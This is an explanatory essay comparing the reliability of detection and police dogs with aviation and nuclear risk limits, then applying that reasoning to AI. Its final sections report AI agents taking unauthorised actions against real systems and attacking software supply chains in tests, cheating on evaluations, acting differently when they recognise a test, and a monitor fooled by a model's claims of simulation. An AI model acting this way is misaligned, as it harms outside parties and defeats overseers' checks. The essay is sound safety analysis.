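Police in New South Wales, Australia, used drug dogs in 470 operations over two years from 2002. The dogs signalled that a person had drugs 10,211 times, and officers found drugs in only 26% of cases, according to *Sniffer Dogs*, an article on the website of the law firm Sydney Criminal Lawyers. The NSW Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers (Drug Detection Dogs) Act 2001* (2006) called the dogs "an ineffective tool for detecting drug dealers". Most of the drugs officers found were small amounts of cannabis for personal use. The ombudsman asked parliament to consider whether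 to keep the law, but the state has since expanded police powers to use the dogs, according to the broadcaster SBS.

Dogs as accurate as those in tests could still produce a result of 26%. As with the warning signs for biting, even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a dog with the Polish error rates and 200 of them carry drugs. The dog would alert to 175 of the carriers and to 5.3% of the other 9,800 people, or 519, so only 25% of its alerts would be correct.

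The table shows the share of alerts that would be correct if dogs kept the same error rates while targets became rarer.

| Searches with a target present | Polish police tests (88% found, 5% false alerts) | American professional teams (58% found, 40% false alerts) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 59% |
| 10% | 65% | 14% |
| 2% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The Polish column is probably too favourable, because there was apparently always a drug to find in those searches, and a dog might give more false alerts when there is none. The better dogs would produce the New South Wales figure if about 2% of the people they sniffed had drugs, and the worse dogs would produce it if about 20% did. Officers did not search the people the dogs ignored, so nobody knows the real share, and the figure does not measure how many carriers the dogs missed.

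Handlers often explain an empty search by saying the dog smelled drugs that were no longer there. This is plausible, since the Polish dogs could still detect drugs at a site at least 48 hours after someone removed them. Some of the 74% may therefore have handled or smoked cannabis that week. In those cases, the dog would have been right about the smell, but the police would still have searched someone in public who had no drugs.

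Rare targets can also make the dogs themselves less accurate, because a dog that seldom finds anything gets few rewards for searching. When researchers hid a target in only 10% of searches, 23 working dogs were accurate 67% of the time. The researchers then gradually made targets rarer in training for some dogs, while the others still trained with a target in 90% of searches. In a new test with few or no targets, the dogs trained with rarer targets were 93% accurate and the others 82%.

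*Insights from the field* (2026), by Sucher, Medrano and colleagues, reports a survey completed by 62 American handlers of explosives dogs. Certification was compulsory for 92%, but 26% used no formal training guide. In interviews, handlers said that tests differ from field work and asked for practice with distractions and rare targets.

### When the handler expects to find something

The best-known evidence on handlers' influence comes from *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011). In the experiment, 18 drug and explosives teams each carried out eight short searches in a church. The researchers falsely told the handlers that a piece of paper marked the location of a scent in some of the rooms. Some rooms contained sausages or tennis balls to attract the dogs. None contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was wrong.

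The handlers called 225 alerts. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) reports at least one alert in 85% of the searches, and one team apparently called none. That team accounts for 8 of the roughly 21 searches without an alert, which was the correct result, so the other 17 teams got only about one search in ten right.

The total number of alerts hardly differed between the four kinds of room, but the paper markers changed where the alerts occurred. Handlers reported more alerts at the paper than at the hidden sausages and balls, so the handler's beliefs mattered more than the dog's interest. A handler can unintentionally cue the dog by slowing down, staring at a spot or tightening the lead. Handlers can also mistake ordinary sniffing for an alert.

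Ensminger and Papet, who runs a company called K9 Resources, raise several objections:

- The experimenters had carried bagged marijuana and gunpowder into each room at the start of the day, to convince the handlers that they were hiding samples. Some scent could have remained.
- No room was truly blank, meaning one that the samples had never entered.
- Nobody filmed the searches, so it is impossible to tell whether the dogs gave their trained signal or the handlers imagined it.
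- Handlers seldom have such strong reason to expect a find. The experiment resembles a search of a car that police have watched someone load with drugs more than an ordinary traffic stop.

Leftover scent might explain why there were so many alerts, but it can't easily explain why they clustered at the paper or why no dog alerted at the doors where the containers had stood. The lack of a blank room is a more serious problem. All the handlers had reason to think there were samples in the building, so the study can't show how many false alerts they would have called without that belief.

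DeChant and colleagues tested a milder form of expectation. They told half the handlers that there were two targets and that one room was empty, and told the others nothing about the number. The two groups called false alerts in the empty room about equally often. With ten professional teams in each group, only a very large difference would have shown up. The researchers also repeated the test with 39 hobby teams. Two of the eight hobby handlers who had been told the number and had already found both targets still called an alert in the last room.

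Little research followed for years. Dog trainers denounced the church study, and Lit could not get handlers to cooperate again, according to WSIU, an American public broadcaster. Cynthia Otto of the Penn Vet Working Dog Center told the station that handlers had felt "duped", but that some were now willing to look at the problem.

Handler influence matters in court because police treat a dog's alert as a separate reason to search. If the officer's suspicion caused the alert, the alert adds no evidence. An Arizona judge rejected a dog that alerted at nearly every car it sniffed, observing that police would have little need for a dog if all those cars smelled of drugs.

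### Two dogs on one minefield

A miss is most serious in a minefield, because people will walk on and farm the ground that a dog has passed. Because dogs can miss mines, the United Nations' International Mine Action Standards require a dog and its handler to pass an accreditation test on buried targets before they work in a real minefield, and a second dog normally searches the same ground.

Testing a detection dog with its own handler makes sense, because the dog's performance partly depends on who is handling it. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine detection dogs found fewer targets with an unfamiliar handler than with their own, and three did not work for the new handler at all.

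An accreditation test can't easily prove that a mine-detection dog almost never misses. A dog that misses 5% of mines would find all ten mines in a ten-mine test 60% of the time. To be 95% confident that a dog misses fewer than 1%, testers would need it to find 299 mines in a row.

The second search makes up for much of this. If each dog misses 5% of mines and their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a particular mine is

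0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400

One dog would leave an average of ten mines in a field of 200, and a second dog's search would reduce that average to 0.5. About 39% of such fields would still contain at least one mine after both searches.

Now suppose that both dogs trained on the same samples and that neither can recognise 2% of the mines, perhaps because those contain an unfamiliar explosive. Each dog still misses 5% overall, so it misses 3.06% of the mines it can recognise. The chance that both miss a mine becomes

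0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² = 0.021, or one in 48

That is eight times the rate for unrelated misses, and sending in more dogs hardly helps.

| Dogs that search the field | Mines left out of 200, unrelated misses | Mines left out of 200, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 4.0 |

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several units fail together because they share a flaw, as copies of one AI model would. The dogs' results would not reveal the flaw. If both dogs searched before anyone dug up the mines, the capture-recapture formula used earlier for bite victims would estimate a total of 196 mines, leaving out the four that neither dog can smell. Testers would also miss the flaw if they buried the same samples that the dogs had trained on.

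Detection dogs can fail to recognise a substance they were trained to find when it is mixed with others. The review *Canine Olfaction* describes an experiment with dogs trained on potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some home-made explosives. When tested on four explosive mixtures containing it, 87% of the dogs missed at least one. Dogs with an independent 40% chance of missing each mixture would produce the same figure, so it does not show that the dogs missed most of the mixtures. In another experiment, dogs trained on ammonium nitrate had trouble recognising it when it was mixed with powdered aluminium, and some did no better than chance.

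Sucher and colleagues found that some American handlers could not get certain explosives to train with and were unsure how well their dogs would recognise similar smells. Dogs whose handlers all lack the same material will probably all miss it. A second dog trained on different samples would be a better check. A metal detector might be better still, because it misses mines for a reason unrelated to smell, which is that they contain little metal.

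### Dogs trained to bite

Police patrol dogs have to bite people on command, so a bite can be a success. In the South African exam, the dog must attack a pretend criminal from at least 50 metres away while he fires blanks, hold him until the handler arrives, and let go when told. Training for this starts early. In a test at 12 and 16 weeks, a stranger jumped out in front of each puppy, and a puppy that barked at him or tried to attack got full marks.

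A dog with this training can fail by biting the wrong person, by not letting go, or by turning on its handler. Slabbert and Odendaal call it irresponsible to put an unsafe dog on the street, because it could bite people unnecessarily or injure the officer it is supposed to protect. The pass mark for the South African course is an average of 80%, so a dog that is slow to let go can still pass if it scores well elsewhere.

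The United States has no complete national record of police-dog bites. Loder and Meixner (2019) used emergency-department records to describe the people bitten, nearly all of whom were men. Such records can show how badly people were hurt, but they leave out deployments in which the dog bit nobody. They also seldom show whether the handler ordered the bite, so bites to bystanders and officers are hard to separate from intended ones.

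Rules about when to use police dogs can reduce bites without making the dogs more reliable. Los Angeles police tightened theirs in the early 1990s, and doctors there then treated far fewer people for police-dog bites. Suppose a force deploys its dogs 1,000 times a year and they bite someone 30% of the time. If a new rule limits dogs to serious crimes and cuts deployments to 200, bites fall from 300 to 60, although the dogs behave as before.

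Retraining the dogs is less certain to work. Some forces teach "bark and hold", in which the dog corners a suspect and barks, biting only if the suspect attacks or runs. Others teach "bite and hold", in which the dog bites whomever it finds. Charles Mesloh's 2006 study of police dogs in Florida found that the dogs trained to bark and hold bit in a larger share of arrests. Forces chose their own method, so those with bark-and-hold dogs may have sent them after more dangerous suspects. A dog may also find it hard to judge whether a frightened person who moves is attacking, running away or flinching. To settle the question, forces would have to record every use of a dog, including those without a bite, and whether the handler had ordered each bite.

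## The reliability asked of technologies that can kill many people

No government has set a maximum rate at which dogs may hurt people by mistake. Regulators have set such limits for airliners and nuclear power stations, and have also limited the yearly risk of death that an industry may impose on one person. When the risks are expressed in the same units, a dog does better against these limits than its bite record suggests.

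### One in a billion per flight-hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires makers of large airliners to sort possible system failures by how much harm each would do, and it allows the worse ones less often. The FAA's guidance on this rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the limits as average probabilities per flight-hour. A failure that might injure passengers may happen no more than about once in 100,000 hours, and one that might kill or badly injure a few of them no more than about once in 10 million. The limit for a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, is about once in a billion hours.

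Because the limit is approximate, the FAA may accept a calculated rate of three in a billion. It allows much less leeway on a second condition, that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. With rare exceptions, a maker therefore cannot rely on one part without a backup, however reliable that part is.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from dividing a target for the whole aircraft among its possible failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, all of an aircraft's systems together should cause fewer than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that, or one per billion hours. Someone who flew ten hours a year in aircraft that only just met the overall target would have about a one-in-a-million chance each year of being in such an accident.

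### Tolerable and acceptable risks in Britain

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), started from the risk to a person rather than the reliability of the machine. In 1986, a public inquiry into a new nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk people should tolerate. HSE's revised guidelines, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), divide yearly risks of death into three regions.

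- **Unacceptable:** more than 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public.
- **Broadly acceptable:** less than 1 in a million. Operators must keep up their precautions but need not pay for better ones.
- **Tolerable:** anything in between, provided the operator has made the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. Operators must keep spending on safety until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

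The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees Britain's nuclear sites, has no formula for deciding when the cost of a safety measure is "grossly" disproportionate to its benefit. For high risks, ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) starts from a factor of ten, so an operator might have to spend £10 million to prevent £1 million of expected harm.

HSE based these levels on risks people already lived with. One in 1,000 was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. The limit for the public was ten times lower, which happened to match the yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident, and 1 in a million was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home. British roads have become much safer since 1992, so the limit for the public is now higher than the traffic risk that made it seem reasonable, but regulators have kept it. HSE's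 *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the approach to other industries, and ONR still uses the same levels.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) also limits how often nuclear accidents may happen. The worst class of accident is a release that would give someone living nearby a radiation dose of more than 1,000 millisieverts. HSE estimated in 1992 that a dose of 1,000 millisieverts carries about a 1-in-20 chance of a fatal cancer. The limit for such a release is 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and the objective is 1 in a million. For accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and the objective is 1 in 10 million. A 2026 draft of the principles keeps these figures.

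These limits guide inspectors and are not law. A plant that exceeds one may keep running for a time if its operator can show that no practicable improvement is available in the short term, but ONR will consider shutting it down.

### Why the limit tightens as the harm grows

Expected harm is the failure rate multiplied by exposure and by the harm of one failure. A machine that kills one person every 10 million hours has the same expected harm per hour as one that kills 100 people at once every billion hours. The FAA uses these two failure rates as its limits for a failure that kills a passenger and for one that destroys the aircraft. The second limit is a hundred times stricter, but for an aircraft carrying 100 people it only keeps expected harm the same.

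ONR applies the same arithmetic to radiation. It sorts possible accidents into five bands by the dose someone off the site would receive. The lowest band covers 0.1 to 1 millisievert, and its limit is one accident a year. Each higher band covers doses ten times larger and has a limit ten times lower.

Regulators may also want to go further than this and reduce the expected harm itself when one failure could kill many people. HSE observes that people take a single disaster more seriously than the same number of separate deaths. That feeling alone may not justify a stricter standard, since each victim's death matters equally either way, but HSE also points out that a disaster does other damage. The Chernobyl accident seriously disrupted life nearby and deprived the country of a power plant and its electricity, and a large accident can leave land and buildings unusable for years.

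ONR notes that rare, severe accidents leave little historical experience, so estimates of their probability are very uncertain. By contrast, British ministers could change the law on XL Bullies after the dogs had killed people one or two at a time. If one failure could kill thousands, a regulator who waited for such evidence would act too late.

### Dogs in the same units

The table compares HSE's levels with the yearly risk of being killed by a dog.

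| Person at risk | Deaths per million people a year |
|---|---|
| Worker, HSE limit | 1,000 |
| Member of the public near an industrial plant, HSE limit | 100 |
| Member of the public near a new nuclear power station, HSE benchmark | 10 |
| American baby under 90 days old, killed by a dog, 2000–2009 | 2.1 |
| **HSE's "broadly acceptable" level** | **1** |
| American baby under one year old, killed by a dog, 2000–2009 | 0.7 |
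| Average American, killed by a dog, 2021 | 0.24 |
| Average UK resident, killed by a dog, 2021–2023 | 0.12 |
| Average Briton, killed by lightning, HSE estimate | 0.1 |

In the United States, even in a bad year, an average person's risk of being killed by a dog is therefore about a quarter of the broadly acceptable level. In Britain it is about an eighth.

Averages understate the risk to the most exposed people, however, and ONR normally assesses the most exposed person, such as someone living on a plant's boundary. The rows for babies use the deaths in the American study of 256 fatal attacks and about 4.1 million births a year. The rate for the youngest babies is above the acceptable level, but it applies for only three months, over which a baby's risk is about one in two million. If only babies in the two-fifths of homes with a dog were at risk, their chance of being killed in the first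 year would be about 1.8 in a million. HSE would call that tolerable only if the family had taken every reasonable precaution. At the $10 million per death used earlier for breed bans, removing the risk would be worth about $18 a year, which might pay for a gate even ignoring non-fatal bites.

Society tolerates dogs partly because one failure rarely kills more than one person. HSE gives the same reason for people's indifference to lightning, which usually kills one person at a time and is a very small risk to each of us. Society also tolerates dogs because most owners choose the risk and get companionship in return, and because people judge a familiar danger less harshly than a poorly understood one, such as radiation.

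A low average risk does not guarantee that people will tolerate a danger. The British government banned XL Bullies even though, before the ban, they killed about 3.6 people a year, or about 0.05 per million residents, one-nineteenth of the broadly acceptable level. The risk was much higher for people who lived near one. If all the victims had been among the ten people each dog met most often, those people's risk would have been about 6 in a million a year, based on the number of dogs that owners later registered.

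Dogs can also be compared with machines by failures per hour. The next table counts every hour of a dog's life, every flight hour for an airliner and every hour of the year for a nuclear plant.

| Failure | Per billion hours |
|---|---|
| Airliner, limit: failure that might injure passengers | 10,000 |
| Dog, United States, 1994: bites someone | 9,900 |
| Dog, United States, 1994: bites someone who needs treatment | 1,700 |
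| Airliner, limit: failure that might kill or badly injure a few people | 100 |
| Dog, United States, 2008: puts someone in hospital overnight | 12 |
| Nuclear plant, limit: worst class of release | 11 |
| Nuclear site, limit: accident that kills 100 or more | 1.1 |
| Airliner, limit: catastrophic failure | 1 |
| Nuclear plant, objective: worst class of release | 0.11 |
| Dog, United States, 2021: kills someone | 0.11 |
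| Nuclear site, objective: accident that kills 100 or more | 0.011 |

The average dog's hourly chance of killing someone is about the same as the target that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets for a nuclear plant's worst class of release. ONR and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also set almost the same limit for a disaster, about one in a billion hours, though the FAA's limit covers one type of failure and ONR's covers a whole site.

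The comparison makes dogs look safer than they are because it includes the time they spend asleep or away from people, which is most of their lives. If a dog is close to people for only two hours a day, its rates per hour of contact are twelve times higher. Treated bites would then occur at 20,000 per billion hours of contact, twice the airliner limit for injuries. Deaths would occur at 1.3 per billion hours, still far below the limit for a failure that kills one passenger.

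The harm from one failure makes an even larger difference. An airliner might fly 3,000 hours a year with 150 people on board. If its systems only just met the overall target of one accident per 10 million hours and nobody survived a crash, it would kill an average of 0.045 people a year, as many as 48,000 dogs would kill at the 2021 rate.

### What a clean record proves

We know how often dogs kill because there are so many dogs. For a new machine, we have to establish a very low failure rate before failures happen, usually by running many trials and hoping that none occur.

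Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest failure rate that still fits a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

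p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This rule of three is why 99 trials without a growl from the Budapest puppies could not rule out a true growl rate of 3%, and why a mine-detection dog would have to find 299 mines in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%.

By the rule of three, a dog that has bitten no one in ten years has a bite rate below 0.3 a year, or 30 bites per 100 dog-years. The American average in 1994 was 8.6 per 100 dog-years, so ten years without a bite do not prove that a dog is as safe as average. Proving that would take 35 years, longer than dogs live. Owners are still right to trust such a dog more than a strange one, because they also know that most dogs seldom bite, while the rule of three uses only the dog's own record.

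To prove a failure rate below one in a million a year, testers would need 3 million years of operation without a failure. The roughly 35 power reactors Britain had in 1992 would have needed 86,000 years to accumulate that much operation. American dogs together live 3 million years in about 13 days, but at the 2021 rate they would kill about three people in that time.

If one failure occurs, testers need about 4.7 million years instead of 3 million to support the same claim. In practice engineers would fix the fault, and strictly speaking the count would then start again, because the repaired system might contain a new one.

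### Software and the limits of testing

Computer programs fail when they meet a situation their designers got wrong, not because they wear out as pumps do. A complex program can receive too many combinations of inputs to test them all, but testers can run a sample that resembles real use and apply the rule of three. For a program that shuts down a reactor, 30,000 simulated emergencies without an error would support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per demand. At an hour each, these would take one test rig about three and a half years. In 1992, HSE considered 1 in 10,000 the lowest failure rate that anyone could justifiably claim for such software.

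In 1993, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed why testing could not confirm the failure rates that aviation demands. Confirming a rate of one failure per billion hours requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one computer. Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. Butler and Finelli found that models that predict future reliability from how quickly testers find and fix faults also require far too much testing.

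One way to make software more reliable is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the others can outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands. If just 1% of one version's failures also affect the other, both fail together once in a million, a hundred times as often. Testers cannot simply assume independence, because experiments that HSE cites found that separate programmers sometimes make similar mistakes. Proving that joint failures are as rare as one in 100 million would take 300 million tests.

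In the same year Bev Littlewood, who had advised HSE on its guidelines, and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a clean record says about the future. If nothing else is known about a system that has run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

T ÷ (T + t)

If the only evidence is a failure-free test, a system has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. After 10,000 hours without failure, more than a year of continuous testing, it would still have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Other evidence, such as the quality of the design, can improve this estimate. But an engineer who believes after a test of realistic length that the system fails only once per billion hours must have believed something close to that before the test.

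### What engineers do instead

Engineers calculate a plant's failure rate from parts they can test, because testing the whole plant would take millions of years. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, and an event tree starts with one failure and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of both was the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

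Suppose the main pumps that supply water to cool a reactor fail once in ten years, and each of two emergency pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, the reactor loses all three supplies at a rate of

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in 10 million a year

Testers could support the figure for each emergency pump with 3,000 starts without a failure. The weak point is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. If one in 20 failures of the first emergency pump has a cause that also stops the second, such as a power cut, the rate rises to 1 in 200,000 a year. Common-cause failure was also the problem with two mine-detection dogs that had trained on the same samples. In an HSE example, inspectors worried about a power cut require one emergency pump to run on electricity and the other on steam.

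People can also be a common cause of failure. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling, and at Chernobyl in 1986, staff disabled several safety devices to run an experiment. HSE therefore worries most about mistakes that affect several safeguards at once.

To make software reliable, engineers keep the safety program small, separate it from the program that runs the plant, and back it up with a simpler system that uses no software. They also control how people write and check the program, which the FAA calls development assurance. Sometimes they can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software that relied on one sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down, as it was designed to do. After the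 crashes, Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document such failures and how quickly pilots would respond, and the FAA's 2024 guidance carries out that instruction.

Nobody can attach a precise failure rate to careful programming, so regulators treat a system's calculated failure rate as one piece of evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration says a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive warns against reading "one in a million" literally and takes it to mean about a hundred times less likely than dying in a car crash that year. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors not to be drawn into arguments over small changes that would bring an estimate just under a target.

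Regulators sometimes set no numerical limit. The FAA exempts emergency exits and lighting from its probability limits because evacuations differ too much for anyone to estimate the odds, and it requires particular designs instead. ONR sets no numerical risk limits for sabotage because an intelligent adversary plans around the defences.

Fault trees also work only if engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is reasonable to expect for a pump or a valve. Jackson and colleagues argue that fault trees are a poor fit for general-purpose AI, which works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

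## Dog-level failure rates in highly capable AI

Fault trees may not suit general-purpose AI, but we can still use multiplication to estimate what a dog's failure rate would mean in a more capable system. Dogs in the United States killed about 0.9 people per million dogs in 2021. If a company ran ten million copies of an AI model all year, and each copy were as likely as a dog to cause a fatal failure, about 9 people would die that year, assuming one death per failure.

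A more capable system could kill many more people in one failure, for example by shutting down a power grid. The table uses the same failure rate as for dogs and increases only the harm per failure.

| People killed by one failure | Expected deaths a year | Yearly risk per million people, spread over 8 billion | How rarely the ten million instances would have to fail to keep deaths at 9 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
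| 1 | 9 | 0.001 | Once in 6 weeks |
| 100 | 900 | 0.1 | Once in 11 years |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 11 | Once in 1,100 years |
| 1 million | 9 million | 1,100 | Once in 110,000 years |

Britain's workplace safety regulator calls a level of 1 broadly acceptable. In the third column, 0.1 is well below that level, 11 is tolerable only with every reasonable precaution, and 1,100 exceeds even the regulator's limit for workers.

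If one failure could kill a million people, the ten million instances together could fail no more than once in 125 years to stay within the broadly acceptable level, which is about 1,100 times less often than dogs would. Britain's limit for a nuclear accident that kills 100 or more people, 1 in 100,000 a year, would require a rate about 900,000 times lower than a dog's. A dog's failure rate is therefore acceptable only in a system that can do roughly as much damage as a dog. If a failure could kill everyone, expected deaths per year would not be a useful measure, because no one would survive the first failure.

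A yearly rate also leaves out how much an AI instance does in a year. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts language model use at billions of queries a day. If each American dog had 20 close encounters with people a day in 2021, dogs killed someone in about one of every 8 billion encounters. An AI service that answered a billion queries a day with the same fatality rate per query would kill someone about every eight days.

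### One flaw in every copy

The table treats the instances as ten million separate animals. Dogs have separate brains and histories, but all instances of an AI model run on the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A situation that makes one instance fail will probably make others fail too. This is a common-cause failure, like that of two mine-detection dogs trained on the same samples.

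If the ten million instances fail independently and each failure kills one person, the yearly death toll will nearly always be between 2 and 18. If instead every failure comes from one shared flaw, and its trigger reaches all the instances at once, the average is still 9 deaths a year, but there would be no deaths for about a million years and then ten million at once. With independent failures, the company would see a death within weeks and could look for the fault, but it would have no warning of the shared flaw.

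Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reports four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 all attacked the same company, which shared a name with the exercise's fictional target.

Safeguards can share a flaw with the model they check. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors would have missed the worst incident because they accepted the model's repeated written claims that its surroundings were a simulation. The cyber filters on one of Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three incidents that the company examined in depth.

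Shared weights also have advantages. Testing one copy of an AI gives evidence about every copy, whereas an owner learns little about other dogs from years with one. Developers can also correct every copy at once.

### What tests have measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. The models worked as agents, carrying out many steps without human direction. In 10 of the runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

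Nine of those 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which misbehaved in 21% of its 43 runs. The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models did not misbehave, but they had only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would get through nine without misbehaving about one time in 13. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

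In September, AISI reported that in simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web.

Other tests give very different rates. The Decoder, another technology news site, reports that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of AISI's cybersecurity test runs. Cheating is a milder failure that includes taking prohibited shortcuts. When Anthropic rebuilt its worst incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. In a separate simulation, Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket.

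| Evidence | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident | Severely harmful action | Mythos 5 about 80%; Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% |
| AISI's simulation, September 2026 | Unsanctioned supply-chain attack | GPT-6 Astra 29.2%; GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3% |
| AISI's exercise with live internet, July 2026 | Unsanctioned action against outsiders | Mythos 5 21%; GPT-5.6 Sol 3%; all seven models 8% |
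| Tasks described by Socket | Serious flag | GPT-6 Astra 0.06% |
| Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts | Unauthorised access to a real outside system | 7 runs, or one in 69 million |

These rates range from 80% to one in 69 million mainly because the denominators differ, as they do for dog bites. Anthropic built its simulation around a situation that had already led to an attack. The company's search covered a very wide range of transcripts, and in most of them the model probably had no access to an outside system. The ranking of models can also change between measures. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulation, but Sol received 73 serious flags in the comparison that Socket describes, about twice as many as Astra. OpenAI also says that, across its own evaluations, Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

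### Why a test rate is not a deployment rate

A tester who takes a bone from a dog measures how often it bites when someone takes its bone. To estimate how often the dog bites in ordinary life, the tester also has to know how often people do that. For an AI model, the equivalent calculation is

Failures per task = share of tasks that create the dangerous situation × failure rate in that situation

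Suppose one task in 100,000 puts a model in a situation like AISI's July exercise, and the model misbehaves in 8% of those. It would then misbehave in one task in 1.25 million, or eight times a day in a service that carried out ten million tasks daily. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts, so nobody can confidently estimate the first number.

The July exercise was also more permissive than ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, a configuration the public cannot buy. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt implied that the task had no solution within its permitted scope. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents which uses of the open internet were allowed. However, some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

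Models may also behave differently in a test because they recognise it as one, which could bias the results in either direction. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they might be more careful when the harm would be real. But when Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In different tests, where models seldom refused to help with safety research, AISI warned that they might be behaving well because they recognised the evaluation.

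### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A test set usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, far too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a million. If 900 queries produce no failures, the rule of three implies only that the failure rate is probably below about one in 300. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to get more information from the same number of queries.

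Researchers measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly generated answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a request for dangerous instructions 99 times in 100 will usually pass a test that generates one answer per query. Researchers can detect that the model sometimes complies by generating many answers or by directly calculating the probability of a particular answer.

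The most dangerous queries matter most, and Jones and colleagues found that their elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. If p is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

−ln p = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. That means −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. According to the formula, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 would therefore have an elicitation probability of about 5%, the worst in 100,000 about 13%, and the worst in a million about 26%. So a model whose worst test query had a probability of about 1% would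 be expected, over a million queries in use, to meet one that makes it fail about a quarter of the time.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their forecasts of how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions were also usually close. But a tenfold error is large when the failure could be a catastrophe, and a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

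Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would require a millionfold extrapolation. The method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. Anthropic's earlier tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope, so no formula fitted to them would have covered that case. Similarly, a dog's record of never biting adults doesn't show how it will behave around a baby.

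### Limits on capability and limits on harm

AI companies mostly decide when to add safeguards by looking at what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cybersecurity rules of three large developers. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels describe capabilities, such as attacking well-defended targets without human help. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold.

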